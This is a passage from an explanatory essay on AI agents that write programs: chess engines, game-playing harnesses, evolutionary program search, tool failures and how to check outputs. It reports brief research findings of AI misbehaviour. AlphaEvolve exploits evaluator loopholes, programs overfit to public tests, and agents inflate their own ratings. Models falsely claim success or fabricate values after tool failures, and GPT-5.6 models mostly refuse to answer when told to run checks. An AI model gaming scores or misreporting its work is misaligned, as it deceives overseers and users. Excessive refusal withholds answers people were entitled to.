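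Looking two half-moves further ahead multiplies the work by 900, so the same engine would need almost three minutes. Engines therefore use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that B guarantees a level position, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that leaves the player behind, without checking the other replies to A. If the program examines the best moves first, it has to evaluate only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions.

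To write a chess program, a model has to know the rules, the search method and a rough way to score a position, but it doesn't have to be able to find the best move itself.

More search makes the same program much stronger. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning roughly two games in three and a lead of 400 about ten in eleven. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) used Stockfish, a leading engine written by people, as an opponent, with different limits on how many positions it could examine per move. Stockfish's rating was 1978 with a limit of 10 positions, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000.

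Speed matters for engines written by models too. Acher and Jézéquel had an agent translate a Java engine into Rust, a fast language, and COBOL, a much slower one for this purpose, while keeping the design the same. The Rust version reached 1922, and the COBOL version reached 1404.

### Playing chess and writing an engine

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested how well more than 50 language models play chess directly. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Most models could not win consistently. Those without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because they failed to give a valid move or command. Some of the best models then played a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest of these, OpenAI's o3 at its low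 reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com, slightly above the average player there.

Direct play has improved a lot since then. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues reported ratings of 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol, after 32 games each against eight engine opponents. Their scale is tied to Lichess, another chess website, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730.

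In early 2026, Acher and Jézéquel asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines in 17 programming languages, with no advice about chess or algorithms. The agents wrote 34 engines, most of which then played a fixed set of rated opponents. The strongest, written in Java, reached a rating of 2096, with a margin of error of 132 points. The median rating was between 1400 and 1700.

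Those engines appear much stronger than o3, which was rated 758, but no stronger than Gemini, which was rated 2201. Both comparisons are rough, because the ratings come from different pools of opponents and the models that played did not write the engines. A clean test would have one model write an engine and then play against it.

*Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a much stronger engine, which Claude coded in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Hogarth estimates its strength at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a long-running rating list for chess engines. The estimate is based on 640 games against four engines with published ratings, and the four results imply ratings between 3150 and 3260. This evidence is more convincing because differences between rating scales are unlikely to explain a lead of 1,000 points over the best direct play.

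The model's memory contributed a good deal to Sable. According to Hogarth, Claude suggested most of the techniques, including the compact board representation, ways to prune the search, and a neural network to score positions. Hogarth set the goals, ran the tests, dropped changes that didn't help, and trained the network on games the engine played against itself.

There are few independent ratings of AI-made chess engines. Banks wrote in *Rexigon chess* that CCRL listed only one, and was reluctant to start testing others. Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?* reports that some are now strong enough for TCEC, the leading championship for chess engines.

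Writing an engine can also be cheaper than having the model play directly. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for GPT-5.6-Sol to play a single game. Acher and Jézéquel's standardised estimate of the cost of writing an engine has a median of about $40 for those in their collection that use mainstream languages. Once an engine is written, each game it plays costs almost nothing.

### Game-playing programs that run without a model

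Chess is an unusually favourable case because so much has been written about chess engines. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of games, using a small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to write the programs. The work began with illegal moves, which had caused 78% of that model's losses in a chess competition. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes scaffolding, which is software around a model that structures how it works. This code checks each move the model proposes and asks for another if the move is illegal. In the most ambitious version, the program chooses every move without using a model during the game.

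The model develops the code as follows:

1. It writes one function that proposes a move from a text description of the board, and another that checks whether a move is legal.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops if it crashes or makes an illegal move.
3. The surrounding software collects up to five of the failed steps, with their error messages.
4. The model reads the code and the errors and writes a new version.
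5. The software adds this version to a tree of earlier ones and picks one to revise next. It favours versions that have scored well but sometimes tries others, so the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

A program that plays on its own scores 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 256 rounds of revision per game and used 89.4 on average.

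They tested the finished programs on 16 one-player games. The table gives average rewards for the eight games in which the program and GPT-5.2-High, a much stronger model playing directly, got different results. The two tied in the other eight.

| Game | Flash playing directly | Program written by Flash | GPT-5.2-High playing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
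| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Sokoban | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.673 | 0.870 | 0.844 |

The programs did better than the model that wrote them in nine games and worse in none. Avoiding illegal moves explains only part of the difference. When Flash played with code that checked its moves, its average rose from 0.673 to 0.745, well short of the programs' 0.870.

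The programs had a higher average than GPT-5.2-High because they won three games by large margins, but they tied eight games and lost five. GPT-5.2-High's biggest win was in Bandit, where the player has to find out which of several options gives the highest reward. GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times, against 20 for the programs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

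Lou and colleagues spent about $640 on the games played by GPT-5.2-High and by GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while running the programs cost almost nothing. This comparison leaves out the cost of developing the programs, which a developer would recover only by using a program often enough.

Flash wrote standard Minesweeper tactics into its Minesweeper program. The program compares the number on each revealed square with the hidden squares around it to deduce which must be mines and which must be safe. If all the hidden squares around one number are also around another, it subtracts the first number from the second to find how many mines are in the remaining squares. It repeats these deductions until they yield nothing new. If no square is certainly safe, it estimates the risk of each and picks the lowest.

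Lou and colleagues did not try to write complete programs for two-player games. A Minesweeper program can reason from the current board, but in a two-player game the value of a move depends on the opponent's replies, so a good program often has to search through possible continuations while it plays. This search requires a simulator that works out the position after any sequence of moves. The model would have to write the simulator too, which Lou and colleagues considered difficult for text games. A chess engine includes such a simulator, but the rules of chess are thoroughly documented, and programmers can check their move generation against published counts of legal continuations.

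For two-player games, Lou and colleagues used only the version that checks moves. With it, Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38%.

Programs also have an advantage in games that call for thousands of quick decisions. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly revised Python programs for three Atari games. The Pong program reached the maximum score of 21, and the Breakout program scored 353, compared with about 30 for a human player. The Space Invaders program scored 1,200, below the human score of about 1,669. The researchers made the task easier by giving the programs the positions and speeds of objects instead of the raw screen image, and they supplied starter code and some strategic hints.

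### Searching for programs in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same approach to mathematics and engineering. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), its first uses included scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and finding faster ways to multiply matrices. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify some of the better ones, scores the results and repeats.

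Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Many required finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. Usually the programs searched for the object within a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, instead of describing it directly. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve selected among the drafts by the quality of the best object each one found. It matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it for several.

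People still contributed a great deal. AlphaEvolve always did better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one case, it failed to find sets of points as small as the best known until the researchers told it that sets of that size existed.

*A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes an agent built on Claude that worked on a packing problem. It had to place 27 circles of any size in a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Cognizant gave the agent a benchmark to test against, but no algorithm. The agent repeatedly changed its program, tested it and recorded the result. It found an arrangement with a total of 2.685979, beating a record of 2.685350 that had stood since 2011. The gain is only 0.023%, but a separate program can check the arrangement in a fraction of a second.

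The agent's program searches only over the positions of the centres. Once these are fixed, finding the radii with the largest sum is a linear program, which existing software can solve exactly. The circles don't overlap if *r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *d<sub>ij</sub>*, where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between centres *i* and *j*, and each radius must also be no larger than the distance from its centre to the nearest side. Cognizant acknowledges that this formulation and the other techniques in its later solver were already known, and credits the agent with combining them.

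Most of the program's ability was present in its first version, which cost about $2.48 to produce and could already find the record arrangement. Cognizant ran each version 50 times and reports that spending another $12 to improve the program raised the success rate from 10% to 14%. That is a change from five successes to seven, which could easily be chance. Even at a 10% success rate, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of finding the arrangement at least once, and the score shows which attempt succeeded.

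The agent later wrote a solver for larger numbers of circles. In the 92 cases from 2 to 93 circles, the solver beat the published record in 21, tied it in 45 and fell short in 26.

Final scores alone can hide how a system improved. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that the most common kind of edit adjusted numerical constants. On the mathematical problems, they also tuned the constants in intermediate programs automatically, using a conventional method. This matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases, so much of the late progress was ordinary tuning.

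Edits that added an outside library were the most likely to raise the score, with 3.6 times the usual odds. This fits the idea that recalled tools are an important source of the surplus, but the evidence is weak. There were only 104 such edits, and this was the only category in which the model's labels did not agree well with human labels.

### When the score is a poor stand-in for the goal

All these cases depend on a trustworthy score or simulator. Chess has fixed rules and clear results, the text games return a reward, and a short program can check a packing of circles. The score makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy, because a model can repair or discard a bad program even if it can't judge the program's output itself. But if the score measures the wrong thing, this process will select programs for that instead of for the intended task.

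Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators. For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative but the evaluator checks only a finite set of points, a program can get a high score with a function that is negative between those points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

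A score can also be accurate but cover too little of the task. Pelleriti and colleagues took competitive programming solutions whose scores had improved on the public tests and scored them again on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. In Kuang and colleagues' Pong experiment, feedback from short stretches of play produced a program that scored at most 7. Adding results from full games, with advice matched to the score, raised this to 21.

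Designing a good score can take more work than the rest of the project. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians are responsible for ensuring that the score reflects the intended mathematics and for proving that a pattern found in test cases holds in general.

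Even in chess, agents can choose a poor way to measure their programs' performance. The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study estimated their engines' ratings as they worked and used the estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. They based these estimates on too few games, with time limits too short for a proper search, and most of the estimates were too high. One agent estimated its engine's rating at 2481, but the measured rating was 1403.

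In a follow-up test, Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on an engine that its agent had rated at 1997 but that measured only 1415. They used the same model but replaced its rating method with games against two reliably rated opponents. The engine improved to 1798 at a cost of about $30. This was a single run, but it suggests that the agent could have written a much stronger engine if it had measured its progress properly.

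## When the tool or the program is wrong

Premise 3 is that the agent can write a correct program, or find and fix the mistakes in a faulty one. A computer runs a faulty program as reliably as a correct one, so the agent has to notice when its first draft is wrong. Often no error message alerts it. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, most of the program failures were silent errors.

### Four kinds of fault

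Suppose someone asks for the sum of the even numbers from 1 to 100, which is 2550. An agent can get this wrong in four ways.

An agent may rely on a broken tool that someone else built, such as a calculator that wrongly shows 2950 even though the agent entered everything correctly. The agent usually can't look inside the tool, so the number is its only clue that something is wrong.

Its own program may crash. If the agent types `rnage` for `range`, Python stops with a message that names the misspelled word.

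The program may also run and compute the wrong thing:

`sum(n for n in range(1, 100) if n % 2 == 0)`

This line adds the even numbers from 1 upwards. But Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the program leaves out 100 and returns 2450. The correct line has `range(1, 101)`.

Finally, the agent may write a correct program for a misread task. If the person wanted the sum of the first 100 even numbers, the answer is 10,100, but the corrected line still returns 2550. Agents can misapply ready-made tools in a similar way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case containing a physical impossibility that none of the eleven models challenged. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, called a tool that does not check whether events are spatially plausible, and took its passing result as proof that the timestamps were in order.

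A crash is obvious, but a tool or program can also return a wrong answer without any error message. Most experiments on these silent errors use deliberately broken tools, because the experimenter can choose the error and knows the right answer. The results are an imperfect guide to how agents handle errors in programs they write themselves. An agent can reread its own code, which makes some mistakes easier to find, but if it misunderstood the task while writing the code, it may misunderstand it again while checking.

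### Models with a broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models detect a broken tool. They generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each one to five models along with a calculator's output. Sometimes the output was correct, and sometimes they had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, a model might receive 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

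| Model | Best result without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with none. The paper's text puts the largest drop from unaided accuracy at 47 points, which matches Command-R, but its full results show that GPT-3.5 lost almost 63. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, even for problems they could solve alone.

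With step-by-step reasoning, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. Sun and colleagues also tested the models on the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's output without supplying an answer. Half the outputs were correct. GPT-4 and Gemini judged 89% to 97% of all the outputs correctly, depending on the prompt. The smaller models, once warned, often rejected correct outputs too.

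### Loud and quiet failures

In that test, the models had a single number to judge. An agent in the middle of a longer task has a plan to follow and may pay less attention to each result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied this situation with 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services over several turns. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults:

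- The call timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected the call because a parameter seemed to have a new name.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Kraishan calls the faults that produce an error message "loud" and the wrong value "quiet". Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. A fifth condition had no fault. The six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model and a model without the extra reasoning. The models ran 1,920 trials. The planned fault never occurred in 226 trials, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 for analysis.

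Another model then read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told which trials contained a fault. Its judgments matched a human reader's in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 936 | 91.3% |
| Quiet fault | 374 | 58.8% |
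| No fault, and the call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three loud faults were within a point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of the result. Agents also reported a problem in about a quarter of the trials where there was none (bottom row), so the 58.8% may include quiet faults they flagged for unrelated reasons. If these rates held and one output in ten were wrong, only about one in five reported problems would be real.

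The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their siblings did on the same tasks and faults. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The Qwen pair showed the clearest gap in noticing, at 16.6 points, while the DeepSeek gap was small enough to be due to chance. Three pairs are too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

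Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. This had no detectable effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points for one Claude model and 2.5 for the other, both within the range of chance. Detection of quiet faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan ran this test only on these two models, so another prompt or model might give a different result.

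Quiet faults seemed to have little effect on the final state of the simulated service. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if that state matched the one from a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for trials with a quiet fault. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But this measure misses the harm that matters most for program-writing. A wrong value that the agent only reads may leave the service unchanged and still end up in its answer to the user.

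### Recovering from a fault

An agent that notices a fault still has to respond to it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. Agents attempted each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. Some faults produced an error code, while others returned well-formed but nonsensical results, such as a negative stock count. Some affected only one call, and others were permanent. Depending on the case, an agent could try again, switch to another tool, or, if no alternative existed, stop and report the failure.

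These are the average recovery rates of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| Fault | With an error message | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one call | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The warning greatly helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% of the tasks when nothing failed. When a silent fault affected one call, it completed 6.75% without the warning and 43.25% with it.

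Zhu and colleagues used different prompts and faults from Kraishan, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Their prompt told the model what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and said that it could stop and report a failure. Their faults included impossible or contradictory values, while a number that is off by 20% can look normal. Stopping also counted as success when a permanent fault made a task impossible, so the permission to stop may explain some of the gain.

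Training can also improve recovery. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples of agents using tools, many of which showed a failure and a suitable response. When a failure occurred in use, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored cases and followed the response recorded for it. The recovery rate of Gemma-3 12B, a fairly small open model, rose from 23.75% to 89.68%, or to 61.4% with training alone. The original model falsely claimed success after 71% of failures, and training and the stored cases together reduced this to about 17%.

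These results are good evidence that agents can learn to handle faults that produce error messages, which made up most of the test, but weaker evidence about silent errors. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how well the trained models imitated GPT-5's idea of a good response.

False claims of success matter because they can hide a failure that the user would otherwise notice. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports passing tests after the test runner has crashed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models received an unusable result from a tool, and 14.10% of their responses either asserted a value that the result couldn't support or invented a reason for declining. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut this to 0.87%.

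### People with a lying calculator

People also accept wrong outputs. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, asked American undergraduates to solve problems with an on-screen calculator that gave some false answers. In Study 1, it added 15% to two of the six answers, so it showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942. The researchers counted students as suspicious for retyping the problem or entering the correct answer despite the calculator's output.

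Studies 2 and 3 raised the error to 120% and added two problems with errors of a different kind. The calculator showed a negative number for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. Study 3 also offered the best performers a chance to win a gift card. The table gives the share of calculator users who became suspicious.

| Problem | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
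| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

(For the top two problems in Study 3, the paper prints 52.21% and 38.30%, which don't match its own counts.)

The students rarely doubted the calculator when it worked correctly. Under 2% retyped the subtraction, and nobody retyped the division. Kraishan's agents doubted wrong results more often than the students did, and right results far more often, although the agents' written remarks and the students' keystrokes are not directly comparable.

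In all three studies, students with higher numeracy, measured by 28 questions on topics such as fractions, probability and estimation, were more likely to become suspicious, but they were no less likely to use the calculator. In Studies 2 and 3, half the students saw the subtraction as a question about a grandmother's age, which the calculator gave as 114, and this familiar setting made them more likely to become suspicious. The prize seems to have made students try harder, since their numeracy scores were higher than in the earlier studies, but they were not significantly more suspicious than students in Study 2. This suggests that the students who missed the errors lacked relevant knowledge more than motivation.

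Sun and colleagues found something similar in language models, which caught more of the calculator's errors on problems they could solve directly. But the larger models also rejected most of the wrong outputs on problems they couldn't solve, so recognising a wrong answer can take less skill than finding the right one.

### When doubt improves accuracy

A simple model shows when an agent should act on its doubts. Let *q* be the chance that the program's output is right, *d* the chance that the agent notices a wrong output, and *f* the chance that it doubts a right one. Whenever the agent doubts an output, it discards it and solves the task directly, with unaided accuracy *a*. Its overall accuracy is then

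*q*(1 − *f*) + *qfa* + (1 − *q*)*da*.

The terms are the chances that the agent keeps a right output, that it discards a right output but finds the answer again, and that it replaces a wrong output with the right answer. An agent that always trusts the program has accuracy *q*. Checking therefore helps only if

(1 − *q*)*da* > *qf*(1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of tasks that checking rescues, and the right side is the share that it spoils.

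As an illustration, take *q* = 0.9, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.25. The values of *d* and *f* are close to Kraishan's rates for quiet faults and fault-free calls, while *q* is invented. Plain trust gives an accuracy of 0.9, and checking gives the following:

| Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.846 |
| 0.79 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 |

If an agent doubts 225 of a tool's 900 right outputs and 60 of its 100 wrong ones, about 79% of the 285 outputs it doubts are right. Replacing those outputs with its own answers therefore does harm unless its answers are right more often than that.

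This is awkward for premise 3, because programs are most useful on tasks where unaided accuracy is low. On the deepest circuits in Koplow and colleagues' experiment, the models almost never succeeded without code. An agent with the illustrative rates of doubt would lose a quarter of its right outputs there and correct almost none of the wrong ones. Better programs raise the unaided accuracy needed for checking to help. If *q* is 0.99, that accuracy must be above about 0.98.

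In the model, the agent is equally good at solving a task directly whether its program was right or wrong. In practice, the same misunderstanding may cause errors in both the program and the direct solution, which would make checking less useful. The model also has a fixed *d*, but the calculator experiments suggest that *d* rises with ability. If so, an agent that is better at solving the task unaided is better both at noticing an error and at replacing the wrong answer.

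An agent that can't solve the whole task can still benefit from checking, for example by raising fewer false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate *f* from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers the threshold from 0.79 to 0.43, whereas catching every wrong output with *f* still at 0.25 lowers it only to 0.69.

When the agent doubts a program's output, it can also write a new program or decline to answer, instead of solving the task directly. If the new program has a 90% chance of being right, regardless of what went wrong with the old one, the agent's overall accuracy in the illustration is 0.93, even if it can't solve the task in text at all. If it declines to answer instead, it answers 67.5% of the tasks correctly and 4% wrongly, and leaves 28.5% unanswered. About 6% of the answers it gives are then wrong, compared with 10% if it trusted every output.

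### Checks that don't require solving the task

The simplest check is to run the program on small cases with known answers. Testing the digit-sum program with an exponent of 15 revealed the caret error this way. The faulty program for adding even numbers returns 2 instead of 6 when the upper limit is 4. One case may not be enough, because with an upper limit of 5 the program leaves out only the 5, which is odd, and returns the right answer.

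An agent can check its program against small cases that it solves without code, since its unaided accuracy is highest on those. In the circuit task, Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 could often solve shallow problems without code, so they could have worked out some small cases to test a program meant for deep ones. The evidence that such tests catch errors is indirect. Chess programmers rely on them to check their move generators, but Pelleriti and colleagues found that a program can also overfit to its tests. Small cases also can't expose a misread task if the agent works out the expected answers from the same misreading. Examples that come with the task are better for catching that kind of error.

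A second program, written independently, can test the full-sized answer. If each program has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and they will rarely return the same wrong number. But two programs written by the same model may share a mistake. If both contain `range(1, 100)`, both will return the wrong sum, 2450. Majority votes failed on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping for the same reason. Checking the answer with a different method is safer. For example, the even numbers up to 100 are twice the numbers from 1 to 50, so their sum is 50 × 51 = 2550.

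The closest experimental evidence comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), which checked the same quantity in two ways. The study began with 15 public research databases that software can query. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result when a request contained some plausible mistake. For example, some ignored a filter if its name was slightly wrong and counted everything, which in one case made the count 691 times too large.

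Their check uses a rule that correct counts must satisfy. Suppose 40 samples come from humans, and 10 of these are from blood. The human samples from blood and those not from blood must add up to all the human samples, so 10 + 30 = 40. If the database ignores the blood filter in both queries, it returns 40 each time, and the sum is 80 instead of 40.

Dip and colleagues tested agents on a simulated catalogue with faults of this kind. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%. Sending every request twice didn't help, because the faults were permanent. When the scaffolding ran the check itself and withheld any count that failed, wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open models and 0.5% for GPT-5.6. The scaffolding did this by leaving questions unanswered, and the open models' correct answers also fell, from 16.4%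 to 2.4% of those runs. When Dip and colleagues later devised new kinds of fault, the scaffolding still let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% without the check.

The agents often failed to act on the check when the decision was theirs. When the scaffolding only warned the open models that a count had failed, they still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Telling them they could say the count was impossible to determine reduced this to 18.2%. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

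Similar rules can catch errors in a program's output. A whole number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every six steps, so it is easy to work out that 2<sup>1000</sup> leaves a remainder of 7. The correct digit sum, 1366, also leaves 7, but the faulty program's answer of 3 does not. Applied properly, this check never rejects a right answer, but it misses any error that is a multiple of 9.

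Rough estimates are less exact but work on more tasks. Fifty even numbers with an average of about 50 should add up to roughly 2,500. This estimate would expose a wrong answer of 25,500 but not one of 2,450. An estimate based on the original wording can also reveal a misread task. If the task asked for the first 100 even numbers, they average about 100 and should add up to around 10,000, not 2,500. People seldom make such estimates, and LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it.

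Sun and colleagues gave models a checklist covering the sign, size and digits of the calculator's answer, which is close to having them estimate it. With step-by-step reasoning, the checklist raised GPT-4's accuracy with the broken calculator from 86% to 91%, slightly more than the general warning did. For Command-R+, the checklist raised accuracy from 60% to 76%, less than the general warning, which raised it to 84%.

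Software can also test whether a result is plausible. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) inferred rules from normal tool results, such as that a certain value is always positive or that one date never comes before another. On difficult ToolMaze tasks, their software flagged 79.6% of silent faults and only 1.39% of sound results. With those rates and *q* = 0.9, the threshold in the checking model would fall from 0.79 to about 0.14. The software did worse on faults based on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. It caught about 46% of these overall, and only 22% of the errors inside plausible-looking text.

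When the software flagged a result, it left the result in place and added a warning that listed other tools the agent could try. Across four models, this raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the warning, and the agents did no better than with no warning.

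## Tasks that a program cannot settle

Many tasks lack definitions precise enough to turn into code, unlike digit sums, legal chess moves and packings of circles. A model can usually tell whether a letter is a complaint, or whether a summary is fair to its source, but it can't write a rule that reliably gives the same verdicts. In these judgement tasks, the right answer depends on reading, seeing or weighing things in ways that the agent can't state as a rule in advance.

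Premise 1 doesn't hold for judgement tasks, because the agent has no procedure to give to a computer, even though it can often do the work or at least recognise a good answer. If it writes a program anyway, it has to use a proxy, a feature that code can measure in place of what it was asked to judge. The program may then return a wrong answer without reporting an error.

Searching through many candidates doesn't solve the problem, because the search needs a way to score them. Nobody has a formula for the fairness of a summary, so an agent that drafts 500 summaries still needs a reader to choose among them.

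### Counting complaints in 1,000 letters

Suppose a company has 1,000 letters from customers and wants to know how many are complaints. Careful readers would agree on 200. (The letters and figures in this example are invented.)

An agent could search for keywords:

`sum(any(w in t.lower() for w in words) for t in letters)`

Here `letters` holds the text of each letter, and `words` is a list such as "complain", "refund", "broken" and "disappointed". The program counts every letter that contains at least one of these words, so it counts "I have never had cause to complain" and misses "This is the third Tuesday I have waited in for your driver." Adding "waited" to the list would catch the second letter, but also "I waited for the sale and got a bargain." The psychologist Donald Norman argued that representations in general leave things out, and a list of keywords does too.

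The agent could instead put all 1,000 letters in its context window and count the complaints as it reads. At 200 tokens a letter, that is 200,000 tokens. A good model would understand all three sentences, but it would also have to keep track of its place and a running total through all the letters.

A third way is to have a program send each letter to a model:

`sum(ask_model(question, t) == "yes" for t in letters)`

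The `question` is "Is this letter a complaint? Answer yes or no." The function `ask_model` sends it to a language model with one letter and returns the reply. The loop makes sure the model reads every letter once, and Python does the adding.

| Method | Complaints missed, of 200 | Other letters counted, of 800 | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 70 | 70 | 200 |
| Reading all the letters at once | 45 | 10 | 165 |
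| One model call per letter | 8 | 12 | 204 |

The keyword search gets the total exactly right only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. It misclassifies 140 letters, far more than either of the other methods. If the company used the results to decide who should get an apology, it would write to 70 customers who hadn't complained and leave out 70 who had.

The total would also be wrong if the mix of letters changed. Suppose the number of complaints halves to 100 the next month and the error rates stay the same. The keyword search finds 65 of the 100 complaints and wrongly counts about 79 of the other 900 letters, so it reports 144. The company sees a fall of 28% instead of 50%. The program that calls a model reports about 110.

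A proxy can still give a good total if somebody measures its errors. Let *h* be the share of complaints that the search finds and *f* the share of other letters that it wrongly counts. If there are *C* complaints among 1,000 letters, the search reports *hC* + *f*(1,000 − *C*), so

*C* = (reported total − 1,000*f*)/(*h* − *f*).

With *h* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.0875, a reported total of 144 gives about 100 complaints, which is correct. But someone has to read a sample of letters to estimate *h* and *f*, and the formula can't identify which letters are complaints. The agent could also label a few hundred letters itself and fit a statistical classifier to them. That would probably work better than a keyword list, but it would still depend on someone's reading of the sample.

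Whether a question calls for judgement depends partly on the data. If the customers had used a form with a box marked "complaint", a program could count the complaints from the ticked boxes, provided the company accepted the customers' own view of whether they were complaining.

### How agents come to use proxies

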